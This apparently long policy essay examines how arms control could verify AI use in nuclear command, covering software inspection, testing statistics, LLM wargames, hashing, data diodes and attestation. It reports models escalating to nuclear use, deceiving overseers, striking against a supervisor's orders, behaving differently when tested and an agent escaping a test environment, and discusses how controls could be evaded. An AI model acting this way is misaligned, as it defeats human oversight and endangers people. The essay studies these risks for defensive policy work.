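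The two sides had also agreed on a threshold before taking any readings. If three warheads gave off three times as many neutrons as one, an SS-20 would read 200 per cent above the benchmark. That is only a rough guide, because warhead designs differ and the pattern of neutrons around the canister also mattered. But it shows why a tolerance of 50 per cent could allow for measurement error without letting an SS-20 pass. If a reading fell outside the tolerance, opening the canister would show whether it held an SS-20.

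The measurement also revealed almost nothing about how the warhead worked, which is among the secrets states guard most closely. It showed the Americans that a missile had one warhead, which Moscow had already told them. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, describes the neutron provision as the only verification measure in the treaty that dealt with the nuclear components. New START kept the method for a narrower purpose. Its inspectors used neutron detectors to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear, as *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) describes.

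Inspectors could also use cruder signs, such as the number of axles on a launcher's chassis. INF documents reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists list this as one way to tell SS-20 launchers from others at the factory that used to build them.

### What software takes away

Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that verification has relied on physical measurements like these, which trained experts can check independently against an objective standard. They say AI offers nothing comparable. Lueck, at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, had reached much the same view in *Machine Learning-Powered Artificial Intelligence in Arms Control* (2019). They are right about software in general, but its properties cause different kinds of problems, some of which a treaty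 might be able to tolerate.

The simplest reason is that software can be copied. A missile is in one place at a time, so when inspectors watched the Soviet Union destroy an SS-20, they knew there was one fewer in the world. By the end of May 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union had eliminated every missile they had declared under the INF Treaty. A model with 235 billion parameters, the size of the Chinese model Qwen3-235B, takes up about 470 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on a portable drive. An official could delete it in front of inspectors and keep another copy in a safe. Testing one copy doesn't show how many others exist or where they run, so inspectors can't verify a limit on numbers by counting copies.

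A model is also easy to change after the inspectors have gone. Fitting a missile with three warheads instead of one takes a crew, a crane and two more warheads, while replacing a model's weights takes about as long as copying a file. The owner may not even need to change the weights, since the same model can behave differently when given new standing instructions or connected to other documents and tools. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on questions of nuclear policy, warns that for this reason any working system with its own set-up needs its own independent tests.

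Because software is easy to change, a benchmark recorded at one inspection may not be valid at the next. The 1989 neutron benchmark stayed valid because the warheads stayed the same, but a benchmark for a model that its owner updates every month would be out of date within weeks. A treaty could forbid changes between inspections, but the owner then could not repair a security flaw in a nuclear command system until the next visit. No military is likely to accept that without an exception for urgent repairs, which would be an obvious way to cheat.

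Software is also hard to find. A satellite can photograph a warning radar, but the picture looks the same whether an officer or a model interprets the returns. Software gives off no signal that can be detected from outside the building, but the computers running it use electricity and give off heat, so some researchers hope that computing power can serve as a substitute physical signal. However, a finished model needs far less computing power than its training did and could run among a command post's ordinary machines. Declarations are also much less useful for software, because an undeclared model, unlike an undeclared missile, would probably never be found.

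Software is harder to verify than a missile partly because the same product can have both military and civilian uses. The SS-20 missile had no civilian use, so an inspector who found one after the deadline for destroying them had found a violation. A language model that summarises intelligence reports may be the same product that summarises insurance claims, so finding it on a military computer doesn't prove a violation. The inspector has to find out what people use it for, which is much harder to observe. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, consider a ban on all military AI infeasible largely because AI has so many ordinary uses, though they think states could restrict particular applications.

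That leaves negotiators with rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find that in wartime states have generally kept such rules less well than complete bans. Britain and Germany tried to spare cities from bombing at the start of the Second World War while still bombing military targets, but the restraint collapsed after German aircraft hit central London by mistake. Lamberth and Scharre point to an important exception in some very complicated missile treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union kept. Those treaties needed only two parties to agree and limited what they built in peacetime rather than what they did in war. A rule for nuclear command would also have the advantage of few parties, but it would have to hold during a crisis, when the missile treaties imposed no new obligations.

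Fujimoto and Benz think the Biological Weapons Convention still lacks a verification system because both governments and private companies do the relevant research, the ability to do it has spread around the world, and most of the equipment has peaceful uses. All of this applies to AI, and they expect software to be even harder to verify because it is intangible and changes quickly.

Under the INF Treaty, if the readings from a missile canister were off, someone opened it and both sides could see how many warheads were there. The equivalent for a model is handing over its weights, but that doesn't help much because inspectors can't see from them what the model will do. In a conventional program, an inspector can look for the line that sends an order if contact with the capital is lost. A neural network has no such line because its behaviour comes from all its parameters together, and Lueck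 notes that even the developers can't always explain how it reached a decision. He was writing about models with thousands or millions of parameters, and Qwen3-235B has many thousands of times more.

Because of this opacity, the parties have no final way to settle a dispute about the threshold. It also undermines the bargain that made the neutron count acceptable, because a state could reveal everything about its model and its rival would still not know whether the model was safe. Lueck mentions that simpler methods, such as decision trees, are easier to follow but usually less accurate. A treaty could in principle require readable software for nuclear warning, at some loss of accuracy. Whether this would make anyone safer depends on how many extra false alarms it caused.

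Some kinds of software are easier to verify than others. A tracking program that runs on an isolated computer at one radar station, written in ordinary code and unchanged for ten years, is in some ways more like an SS-25 missile than a commercial chatbot. Its owner has good reasons not to change it, and a specialist could read its code. Verification is hardest for large learned models that many people use for many purposes, and militaries are now bringing such models into their planning and intelligence work.

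### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Most ways around these problems involve showing inspectors more. In a 2020 passage quoted by Lamberth and Scharre, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman write that the transparency needed to show that a state is complying "might also reveal vulnerabilities" that the other side could use in an arms race or a war. They argue that this tradeoff is a main reason why arms control is rare.

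Inspections can range from a walk around the outside of a building to a complete copy of everything on its computers. More intrusive inspections are more likely to catch cheating, but they also reveal more that would help the inspecting state in a war. The inspecting state needs a minimum level of access for the visit to be worth making, and the inspected state has a maximum above which it would rather have no treaty. They can agree only if the minimum is below the maximum. The neutron measurements left plenty of room between the two, because knowing that an SS-25 has one warhead does not help anyone destroy it.

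A state may be unable to let a rival verify its nuclear warning software without also showing the rival how to defeat it. Suppose the rival is allowed to examine the model that separates real missiles from clutter. With a copy, the rival's engineers could privately try millions of inputs until they found a kind of track that the model overlooks, then make their own missiles produce that kind of track. To judge whether the model is safe, an inspector needs to know how it fails, and an attacker needs the same information to defeat it. Even a single summary figure, such as the share of real launches that the model misses, would be valuable to both.

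The exposure is also permanent, because inspectors keep what they learned after an agreement ends, as they did with New START. A government that considers opening its command software to a rival has to assume that their agreement may end too. States with small arsenals have more reason to worry, since their deterrent may depend on a few launchers or submarines that an enemy cannot find, and a planning system could contain clues to where they are.

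Governments have sometimes avoided the trade-off by monitoring from a distance. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the parties to the SALT treaties and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the first US-Soviet limits on strategic arms, relied on their own intelligence rather than inspections. Satellites could count silos and submarines without anyone needing access to them. The equivalent for software would be to break into the rival's nuclear command network. The rival could not distinguish this from preparations to disable the network, so the monitoring might start the crisis it was meant to prevent.

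The trade-off is therefore a technical problem as well as a diplomatic one. Better techniques could ease it, such as devices that show an inspector only an agreed yes or no, but only if the parties have a question that a yes or no can answer. An inspector could use such a device to check whether a cable is connected, but not whether a model will give bad advice in a crisis, at least at present.

### What a clean test record supports

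A rule that keeps planning computers disconnected from the launch-order equipment doesn't require anyone to predict a model's behaviour. But when a model summarises warnings or ranks options for a leader, its behaviour matters, and testing is the obvious way to assess it.

Let *p* be the chance that a system fails on any one use, and suppose that testers run *n* trials whose results do not depend on one another. The chance that all of them come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who see no failure can't conclude that *p* is zero, but they can rule out any value of *p* that would have made such a clean record very unlikely. The usual convention puts "very unlikely" at less than 5 per cent. The highest failure rate that still fits the record is then the value of *p* that solves

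(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 3/3,000, so testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails less than 0.1 per cent of the time. If officers consulted it 20 times a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would mean about seven failures a year. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million uses, testers would need about three million such trials. A single failure in *n* trials raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the 0.1 per cent claim would then take about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000.

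A computer can run three million trials, but making them independent is much harder because people have to write the scenarios. If testers put each scenario to a model many times, the answers resemble one another, and the trials provide less information than the same number of independent ones would. Statisticians correct for this roughly by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. For example, if testers run 100 scenarios 30 times each and the correlation is 0.5, the divisor is 15.5. The 3,000 trials are then equivalent to about 194 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 1.5 per cent, fifteen times weaker than if all 3,000 were independent.

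Jensen and colleagues, for example, collected 380,560 responses from eight models for their benchmark, but all of them came from 151 scenarios that two specialists in international relations wrote. The statistical analysis treats the scenario as the basic unit. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose to use a nuclear weapon in the 76 scenarios about escalation. By the 3/*n* rule, this result is compatible with a model that would choose to use one at least once in nearly 4 per cent of such scenarios, if each were run a similar number of times.

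Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. This is fairly easy for warning software, where a false alarm is clearly a failure, but it may be impossible for software that gives advice. Jensen and colleagues set no correct answers because experts on nuclear strategy disagree sharply. Some consider a recommendation to threaten nuclear use an error, while others consider it sound deterrence. Two governments that wanted a limit on failures by decision-support software would first have to agree on what counts as good advice in a war between them.

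### Why a crisis may not resemble the trials

The 3/*n* bound applies only to situations like those in the tests. Suppose a warning system fails once in 100,000 ordinary cases but once in five cases of a kind that arises only in a severe crisis. If the testers have only ordinary cases, the system has about a 97 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 trials. They would then correctly calculate from these results that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent, but the system would still fail in 20 per cent of the crisis cases.

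There are good reasons to expect such a gap in nuclear command. Training and testing both have to rely on synthetic data, and the engineers who create it can include only what they have thought of. In a real crisis, an adversary may also try to fool the system with decoys, jamming or false messages, chosen because the system handles them badly.

Small changes in the wording of a question can also affect a model's answers. In the benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the share of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers that involved nuclear threats or nuclear use by 8.3 percentage points, though most of the eight models changed much less. Which country the model was advising had a larger effect. Averaged over all the models, that share was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when they advised the United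 States. Jensen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. An inspector who tested a rival's system only in English could therefore miss how it behaves in the language the rival's officers use.

Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, so clean results may show only how a system behaves under test.

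### Models in simulated crises

Several research groups have placed language models in simulated conflicts to see whether the models escalate. These experiments are the closest thing to public evidence on how such models would behave in a nuclear crisis.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran one of the first wargames with language models as the players. In each game, copies of the same model controlled eight invented nations over 14 simulated days. Each day, a nation could send messages and take up to three of 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The games started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the prompts told the models that their actions had real consequences. Rivera and colleagues scored escalation by the severity of each action. All five models, including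 GPT-4 and Claude 2, showed some escalation, often suddenly and with no predictable pattern. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear strikes were rare.

These models are now of historical interest. One of them, GPT-4-Base, had not been trained, as commercial models are, to follow instructions and avoid harm, so Rivera and colleagues kept its results separate. They also cautioned that their prompts probably affected the outcome.

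Later experiments ran 14,400 simulations on twelve newer models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5. The researchers recorded whether a model took a catastrophic action or deceived its overseers, rather than scoring it on an escalation scale. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the models did both without being instructed to, some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not remove the problem. The scenarios were built to bring out conflicts between being helpful, harmless and honest, so the results show that such behaviour is possible under pressure, but the rates would not carry over to ordinary use.

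Kenneth Payne of King's College London published the most detailed of these games in February 2026. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a numerical value to measure escalation, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. An accident rule occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

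The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne wrote in a blog post that battlefield nuclear weapons were used in almost all games, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). The 95 per cent figure in his paper is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, a milder step than using the weapons. All-out war was much rarer. The percentages in the table correspond to one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2, and in both GPT-5.2 cases the accident rule had turned a lesser choice into all-out war.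 No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession.

A clean record over so few games, such as Claude's zero in the last column, is weak evidence that a model will avoid all-out war. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself. Even if those 14 results were fully independent, a record of zero would be compatible with a true rate of all-out war as high as 19 per cent in games of this kind.

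For test designers, the most useful result is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time in open-ended games but every time in games with a fixed deadline. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns, and its opponent, Gemini, came to expect further restraint. On turn 19 GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule then raised to all-out war. More observations from the first 18 turns would not have helped an inspector, because the conditions had not yet changed. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. Still, real nuclear decisions have deadlines, and GPT-5.2 would have appeared much more restrained in a test without them.

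GPT-5.2 also took part in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, where it looked far more cautious. The models answered single questions by choosing from five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. None of the eight chose nuclear use in 2 per cent or more of its answers. Part of the gap arises because the benchmark counts single answers, while Payne counts whole games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2 per cent chance on each of 16 turns would produce at least one nuclear use in about 28 per cent of games, still well short of 64 per cent. The rest presumably arises because fighting an opponent who keeps escalating differs from answering a single question. Inspectors enforcing a treaty limit on "the rate of nuclear recommendations" would get very different results depending on which of the two experiments they copied.

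The benchmark also measured whether a model gives the same answer twice, which a game played once cannot show. Each model answered every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

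If a government claimed that its language model would never recommend nuclear use, a few games could prove it wrong. But the experiments can't establish how often a real command system would fail. The models in Payne's games played leaders who wanted to win, the deaths existed only as text, and the instructions gave one leader a reputation for unpredictability. A deployed system would more likely advise a person, work from classified documents and follow instructions that its owner had written to restrain it. Those instructions might make it safer than the models in the experiments, but a rival would have no way of knowing whether they did.

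It is also unclear how people would have done, because Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models' answers. They cite an earlier wargame about a conflict between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. That is some reason for concern, though human players in wargames don't face real consequences either.

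Payne thinks simulations of this kind can be a powerful tool for strategic analysis if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. Fujimoto and Benz, however, conclude from the first two experiments that if militaries deployed such models today, no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced. Their conclusion holds for an agreement that depends on predicting what a model will recommend, but it is too broad, because a rule that keeps models away from launch equipment would not depend on such predictions. Their argument is strongest for decision support, where the model does not control weapons and any harm comes from its advice.

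### Reading the model from the inside

Inspectors might try to examine how the model works, since testing from outside leaves so much open. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to break a neural network down into parts and concepts that people can understand. They might find, for instance, that a certain pattern of internal activity appears whenever an image contains a bright cloud. In 1983 sunlight reflecting off clouds caused the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed, so the owner of a warning model would want to know if its alarms depended heavily on such a pattern. Engineers could then test the model on images with many bright clouds.

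For now, interpretability can mainly suggest where a model may go wrong and help testers decide where to look. The state that owns the model stands to gain the most from this. Interpretability is much weaker as evidence between rival states. Fujimoto and Benz judge that the methods are not yet mature enough to give conclusive results that AI experts everywhere would accept. Both sides accepted the neutron measurements because Soviet escorts and American inspectors each recorded the data and compared it with the same benchmark. Two teams interpreting the same network could describe it differently, and no agreed standard exists for deciding which team is right.

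The method is also better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. If researchers find a component that pushes a model towards recommending a strike, they have a definite result they can test. If they find nothing, the component may be absent or they may have missed it among hundreds of billions of parameters. Researchers also need access to the weights, so a state would have to reveal its most sensitive secret to obtain evidence that its rival could still reject.

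Many models now write out their reasoning in plain language, which is far easier to read than their weights but is an uncertain guide to what they will do next. Payne's games produced about 780,000 words of this reasoning. In one game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's repeated bluffs might be hiding preparations for a real strategic strike, then predicted that the opponent would only make a threat. GPT-5.2 described its nuclear campaign on turn 19 as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". Fujimoto and Benz imagine a more dangerous case, in which a command system displays correct procedures and harmless explanations while its internal processing moves towards recommending a first strike. Nobody has reported such a system in military use, but an inspector who had only the written explanations could not rule one out.

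## Inspecting nuclear command systems and weapons for AI

Even if inspectors can't predict what a model will recommend, they may be able to find out whether a system contains AI and which equipment the AI can command. Mittelsteadt focuses on these narrower questions in his report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. His main example is an armed drone whose owner has promised that only a human can order it to fire. His methods only partly apply to a nuclear command system, which is far larger and more secret than a drone.

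### Finding the AI and tracing its commands

Mittelsteadt argues that inspectors would not need all of a system's software to check that a human controls it. Many experts had assumed that inspectors would need all of it, since any part they did not see could hide a program that controlled the weapon. Mittelsteadt treats a drone as a set of subsystems, such as navigation, communications and weapon release, most of which can stay closed. Inspectors would assume that the closed parts, which he calls quarantine zones, contain AI. The owner would open only the subsystems that a human must control, the verification zones, and inspectors would trace where their commands come from. The system fails if a command can arrive from a closed part, because AI could have sent it. It passes if every command leads back to a human through equipment that the inspectors can examine.

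In nuclear command, the closed zone could contain the warning and planning computers, and the open zone could contain the equipment that transmits launch orders. Inspectors would then never need to see the planning software. But Mittelsteadt expects states to keep their most secret technology out of the open zones. That is harder with launch-order equipment than with a drone's weapon release, because launch-order equipment holds the codes that stop unauthorized people from issuing an order. Negotiators might have to keep the open zone very small, perhaps limiting it to the area around the sockets where cables enter.

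A hidden link would defeat this check. So would an officer who copies a target list from a planning screen into the launch-order equipment with little thought, because the officer still counts as a human source. Tracing commands can therefore show that AI is unable to send an order, but not that a person considered the order before sending it.

Where zones have to exchange data, Mittelsteadt proposes a checkpoint, a short program that accepts only certain messages from certain senders. Inspectors could read this ordinary code instead of examining everything behind it. He also describes a mixed version, the "centaur checkpoint", which might let a navigation AI send coordinates but not an order to fire. That compromise would be contentious for nuclear weapons because Kimball and others want to keep AI from selecting targets at all. A checkpoint may also slow the system down, and a rival who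 read its code would learn exactly which messages get through. The owner could also replace the checkpoint soon after the inspectors leave.

Inspectors who are not allowed to read code could look for AI chips instead. These chips carry out many calculations in parallel, at lower precision and with faster access to memory. A subsystem that has no such chip, and no connection to a computer that has one, probably does not run a large model. Examining a circuit board also exposes less about a system than reading its code does. Mittelsteadt recommends checking for chips only as a first step, because ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly.

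The chip test is much less useful now than when he proposed it in 2021. He relied on a McKinsey forecast that chips made only for AI would soon account for 70 per cent of the chips in AI systems, which would have made most such systems recognisable from their hardware. Manufacturers now build AI circuits into the processors of ordinary laptops, so finding one proves very little. The test also suits drones better than command posts, because a large drone has to react in a fraction of a second, while a program that drafts a summary for a leader can take a minute on an ordinary processor. The test might still work on old, single-purpose equipment, such as a launch console, which has no obvious need for a powerful processor of any kind.

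### Checking that nothing has changed

Owners can alter software as soon as the inspectors leave, so Mittelsteadt adds three ways to detect changes. The most useful is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a mathematical function calculates from a file. One common function, SHA-256, turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters. Changing one letter would produce a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the text. Inspectors could take home the hash of an approved program and compare it with one taken at the next visit, without holding the program itself.

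A hash can still reveal which program it came from if the program is a commercial product. An inspector could buy every release, calculate the hash of each and see which one matches. The owner can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the file before hashing it, and using the same number each time.

A forger is very unlikely to find a different program with the same hash, since SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible values. Cheating during the measurement is much easier. If the inspected computer calculates its own hash, the owner can program it to display the approved value regardless of what it is running. Inspectors therefore need a trustworthy device that reads the storage directly. When a hash changes, they learn only that the file differs, not whether the change is a security repair or a hidden launch routine.

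Mittelsteadt suggests fitting a device that periodically calculates the hash and broadcasts it to an observer. Militaries might tolerate this on a drone, but few would install a transmitter in a nuclear command post at a rival's request. They might instead accept a sealed recorder that inspectors read on their next visit.

His second method, obfuscation, scrambles a program so that it runs as before but people cannot read it. Inspectors could keep the scrambled copy and compare it with later ones. He cites an assessment from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that breaking the best techniques of the time took about a day of effort. Even with better scrambling, a rival could still run a copy of warning software to look for missile tracks that it overlooks.

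The remaining method uses the electromagnetic radiation that computers give off as they run, known as Van Eck radiation. A sensor beside the computer would learn the normal patterns and flag any unfamiliar one. It would detect the effects of the code without reading the code itself. Mittelsteadt cites DARPA-funded research in which a similar technique detected malware more than 99 per cent of the time. But the experiment tested for malicious programs on embedded systems, and nobody has shown that the method works on a large neural network whose activity varies with its input. Worn circuits, power lines and radar jamming can also alter the signal.

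False alarms could overwhelm such a system. If a sensor checked once an hour and wrongly reported a change once in 1,000 checks, it would raise about nine false alarms a year, and 200 sensors would raise about 1,750. Each might require an inspection. Militaries also shield their secret computers so that nobody can pick up this radiation. The sensor would therefore have to be inside the shielding, and the owner would have to be certain that it recorded only what the parties had agreed.

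### Inspecting before the system goes live

All these methods apply to a finished system. Thomas Reinhold, a German arms control researcher, has proposed matching controls to each stage of a military AI system's life, from development and training to deployment and use. Each stage leaves different evidence. When a military orders a system, it writes requirements and signs contracts, some of which become public. Training needs data and computing power, and a large model may need data centres that outsiders can monitor. Testing leaves records. Installation adds cables, racks and chips, and later use produces logs and trained crews.

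Early evidence is easier to share but reveals less about nuclear use, since the same model may also have civilian users. Evidence from live operations reveals the most but is also the most secret. For nuclear command, installation may be the best moment in between, because the equipment is in place but engineers have not yet loaded the codes and war plans. Inspectors could follow the cables, examine a checkpoint and then seal the cabinets. The seals would show whether anyone had opened the cabinets since.

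Starting with new systems is also more practical. Mittelsteadt admits that the parts of existing systems are often too interconnected to divide into zones, and that militaries would have to introduce the design gradually. He compares this with chemical disarmament. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and, when he wrote in 2021, was aiming to finish destroying its stockpile in 2023. Lamberth and Scharre similarly argue that it can be easier to ban a weapon before militaries come to rely on it.

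### Building the rule into the hardware

A state could also make inspection easier by choosing equipment that physically cannot break the rule. In 2024 the US Congress stated that AI must not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions, according to the European Leadership Network's project page *Firebreaks*. A click on a screen might satisfy that wording, but a key that someone has to turn is better evidence because an inspector can see that the circuit stays open until the key moves.

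Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, from November 2026, lists several such designs: launch systems isolated from networks that run analytical AI, one-way "data diodes", analogue fuses and mechanical controls with two keys. The Russian news site does not identify who proposed them, so the list is not evidence of what the three governments discussed. The devices are familiar from industrial safety and computer security, and we can judge them on their merits.

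Physical separation is the simplest barrier. If no cable or radio link joins the planning computers to the launch equipment, software on one side cannot send anything to the other. Inspectors can trace the cables and search for radio parts without seeing any code. They would also need to ask about portable drives, since people often carry files across such gaps. Separation by software is much weaker. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) cites the OpenAI agent that escaped from a test environment that summer and reached outside infrastructure. The commentary argues that assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, and that several layers of barriers should keep AI tools away from data and functions outside their role. It doesn't claim that a language model could break into nuclear command.

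A data diode allows information to travel in only one direction. One common design has a light source at the sending end of an optical fibre and a light detector only at the receiving end. An inspector can open the box and see that nothing could carry a signal back. The diode's direction must suit the rule it enforces. Pravda.Ru describes diodes that carry intelligence into command centres, with a human operator in between. This would stop a compromised command centre from reaching back into the sensors, but a false warning would still reach the command centre. A rule against machine-made launch orders requires that there be no link from planning systems to launch systems, though a diode could carry status reports in the opposite direction.

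The last step in a launch could also depend on a device too simple to program, such as a mechanical switch or a relay (an electrically operated switch). These devices have no memory to hold hidden instructions. Inspectors could compare the device with an agreed diagram, X-ray it and test it. They would have to watch for a substitute with a tiny chip inside, or a wire that bypasses the switch. Two-person controls are just as easy to examine if they use mechanical keys.

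Inspectors can check all four designs without examining code, at least at a declared site. They cannot do the same for a software checkpoint or a two-person rule that consists of two passwords.

Fujimoto and Benz describe the Pentagon's strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which aims to connect sensors and forces across all the services and uses AI to make sense of the data. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. A shared network could give leaders better information, but inspectors would have to trace every new connection.

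States have their own reasons to adopt some of these safeguards. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) divides the protections in nuclear command into authentication of orders, containment of a compromised part, and checks on the order itself, such as requiring more than one party. Torges argues that commanders want the first two because they protect commanders' control, and resist the third because it limits that control. If he is right, inspectors can expect honest cooperation on authentication and containment, and should look hardest for ways to bypass the two-person controls.

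### The Firebreaks project

The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network are working on a fuller list of safeguards in a project called Firebreaks, funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York. They start from the view that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but would not prevent every kind of accident. Scholars of AI policy and nuclear operations will draw up specific measures and test them in tabletop exercises for the United States. Experts on other nuclear-armed states will then judge whether the measures would work there too. Neither the European Leadership Network's page on the project nor the Arms Control Association's shorter *Firebreaks* page lists any of the measures.

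In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) proposes technical talks among nuclear-armed states on automated "firebreaks" in command systems that would disallow AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He would also require military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly calls for cooperative security agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

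The host could demonstrate an automated firebreak by sending a forbidden command from a planning computer while inspectors watched the firebreak block it, but one blocked command doesn't show that it would block all the others. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) draws a parallel with malware that stays inactive until it has left the test environment, and a software firebreak could similarly block commands only during inspections. Having no cable between the systems would avoid that risk, although someone could plug one in after the visit.

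### What warhead inspectors already know

Arms control inspectors have long worked at sites that hold secrets they may not see. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows managed access, in which the inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to rooms that the inspectors pick at random. The state must then try to address their concerns in some other way. In a command post, the host could switch off the displays and drape the encryption machines while inspectors followed the cables. Because a drape could hide the cable they were looking for, the parties would need a rule that every connection to a covered machine stays visible.

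An information barrier is a device that inspects a secret object and shows inspectors only whether it passed. Britain and Norway worked for several years on one for nuclear warheads. It measures the gamma rays from an object but shows only a green or red light, because the measurements could reveal the warhead's design. A similar device for software could read a secret program inside a sealed box and show a green light if the program matched an approved version. It could also check a simple property of a short, conventional program, such as whether any command can pass without a signal from the human console.

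The host may fear that the box records secrets, and the inspectors may fear that the host has rigged it to show green. Building it together helps, particularly if the parts are few and simple. The two sides can also make ten identical units and let the inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and others to take apart at home. If the host had rigged a single unit, it would have only a one-in-ten chance of being used. The unit used on the secret program would stay in the host country, so that nothing it had stored could leave.

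Comparing software with an approved version raises a problem familiar from warhead verification, where a device that compares one warhead with another is useful only if the reference warhead is known to be real. Likewise, a program's hash is useful only if someone has examined the reference program. Inspectors could read the source code of a short checkpoint program in a closed room, watch an agreed computer compile it into machine code, and record the hash of the result. A large model has no comparable text to read. Its hash can show that the command post still has the model it had last year, but not that the model was safe then.

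### Attestation, step by step

Attestation replaces the visiting device with a security chip inside the inspected computer. The chip confirms which software the computer has loaded. Companies already use the technique to check machines in distant data centres.

| Step | What happens | What the inspectors must trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Key | The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip and certifies the matching public key | The manufacturer kept no copy, and the owner cannot extract the key |
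| 2. Start | A small fixed program runs first and hashes the next program before loading it | Nobody has altered the fixed program or the circuits around it |
| 3. Chain | Each program hashes the next, and the chip combines all the hashes into one running value | The chain includes everything that matters, such as model weights and standing instructions |
| 4. Challenge | The inspector sends a new random number | The number reaches the declared computer, not an obedient one next door |
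| 5. Reply | The chip signs the random number together with the running value | The software has not changed since it loaded |
| 6. Comparison | The inspector checks the signature and compares the value with a reference | Someone competent has examined the software behind the reference |

The running value in the third step is what makes the chain hard to falsify. Each time a program loads, the chip calculates

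new value = hash(old value, hash of the program)

A hostile program that loads late cannot erase its entry, because the chip only adds to the value. Restarting the computer clears the value, but the chain then begins again. The random number prevents the owner from recording one good reply and playing it back for years.

Between rivals, the first step is probably the hardest to accept. An American inspector would hesitate to trust a key from a Chinese manufacturer, and a Chinese military would hesitate to put an American chip in its command system. The owner also keeps the computer in its own building and has a state's laboratories and as much time as it needs to attack the chip. A jointly designed chip, made in batches that each side could sample, would reduce the problem. But it would be far harder to examine than a box with a green light, since a modern chip contains millions of components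 or more.

Attestation is also hard to do over one-way links, because the challenge has to go in and the reply has to come out. An inspector at the machine could type the challenge on a small keypad and read the reply from a display. This keeps the network closed but requires another visit. Even a perfect reply covers only one computer and the programs it loaded. It doesn't show who reads the output or what other machines are in the building.

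### Checking some of the servers

A command organisation may have too many computers for inspectors to test each one. Suppose a state declares 200 servers, five of which run unapproved software, and inspectors test 40 at random. The first bad server escapes if it is among the 160 they leave alone, which has a chance of 160/200. If it does, 159 untested places remain among the other 199 servers, so the second escapes with a chance of 159/199, and so on. The chance that all five escape is

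160/200 × 159/199 × 158/198 × 157/197 × 156/196 ≈ 0.32

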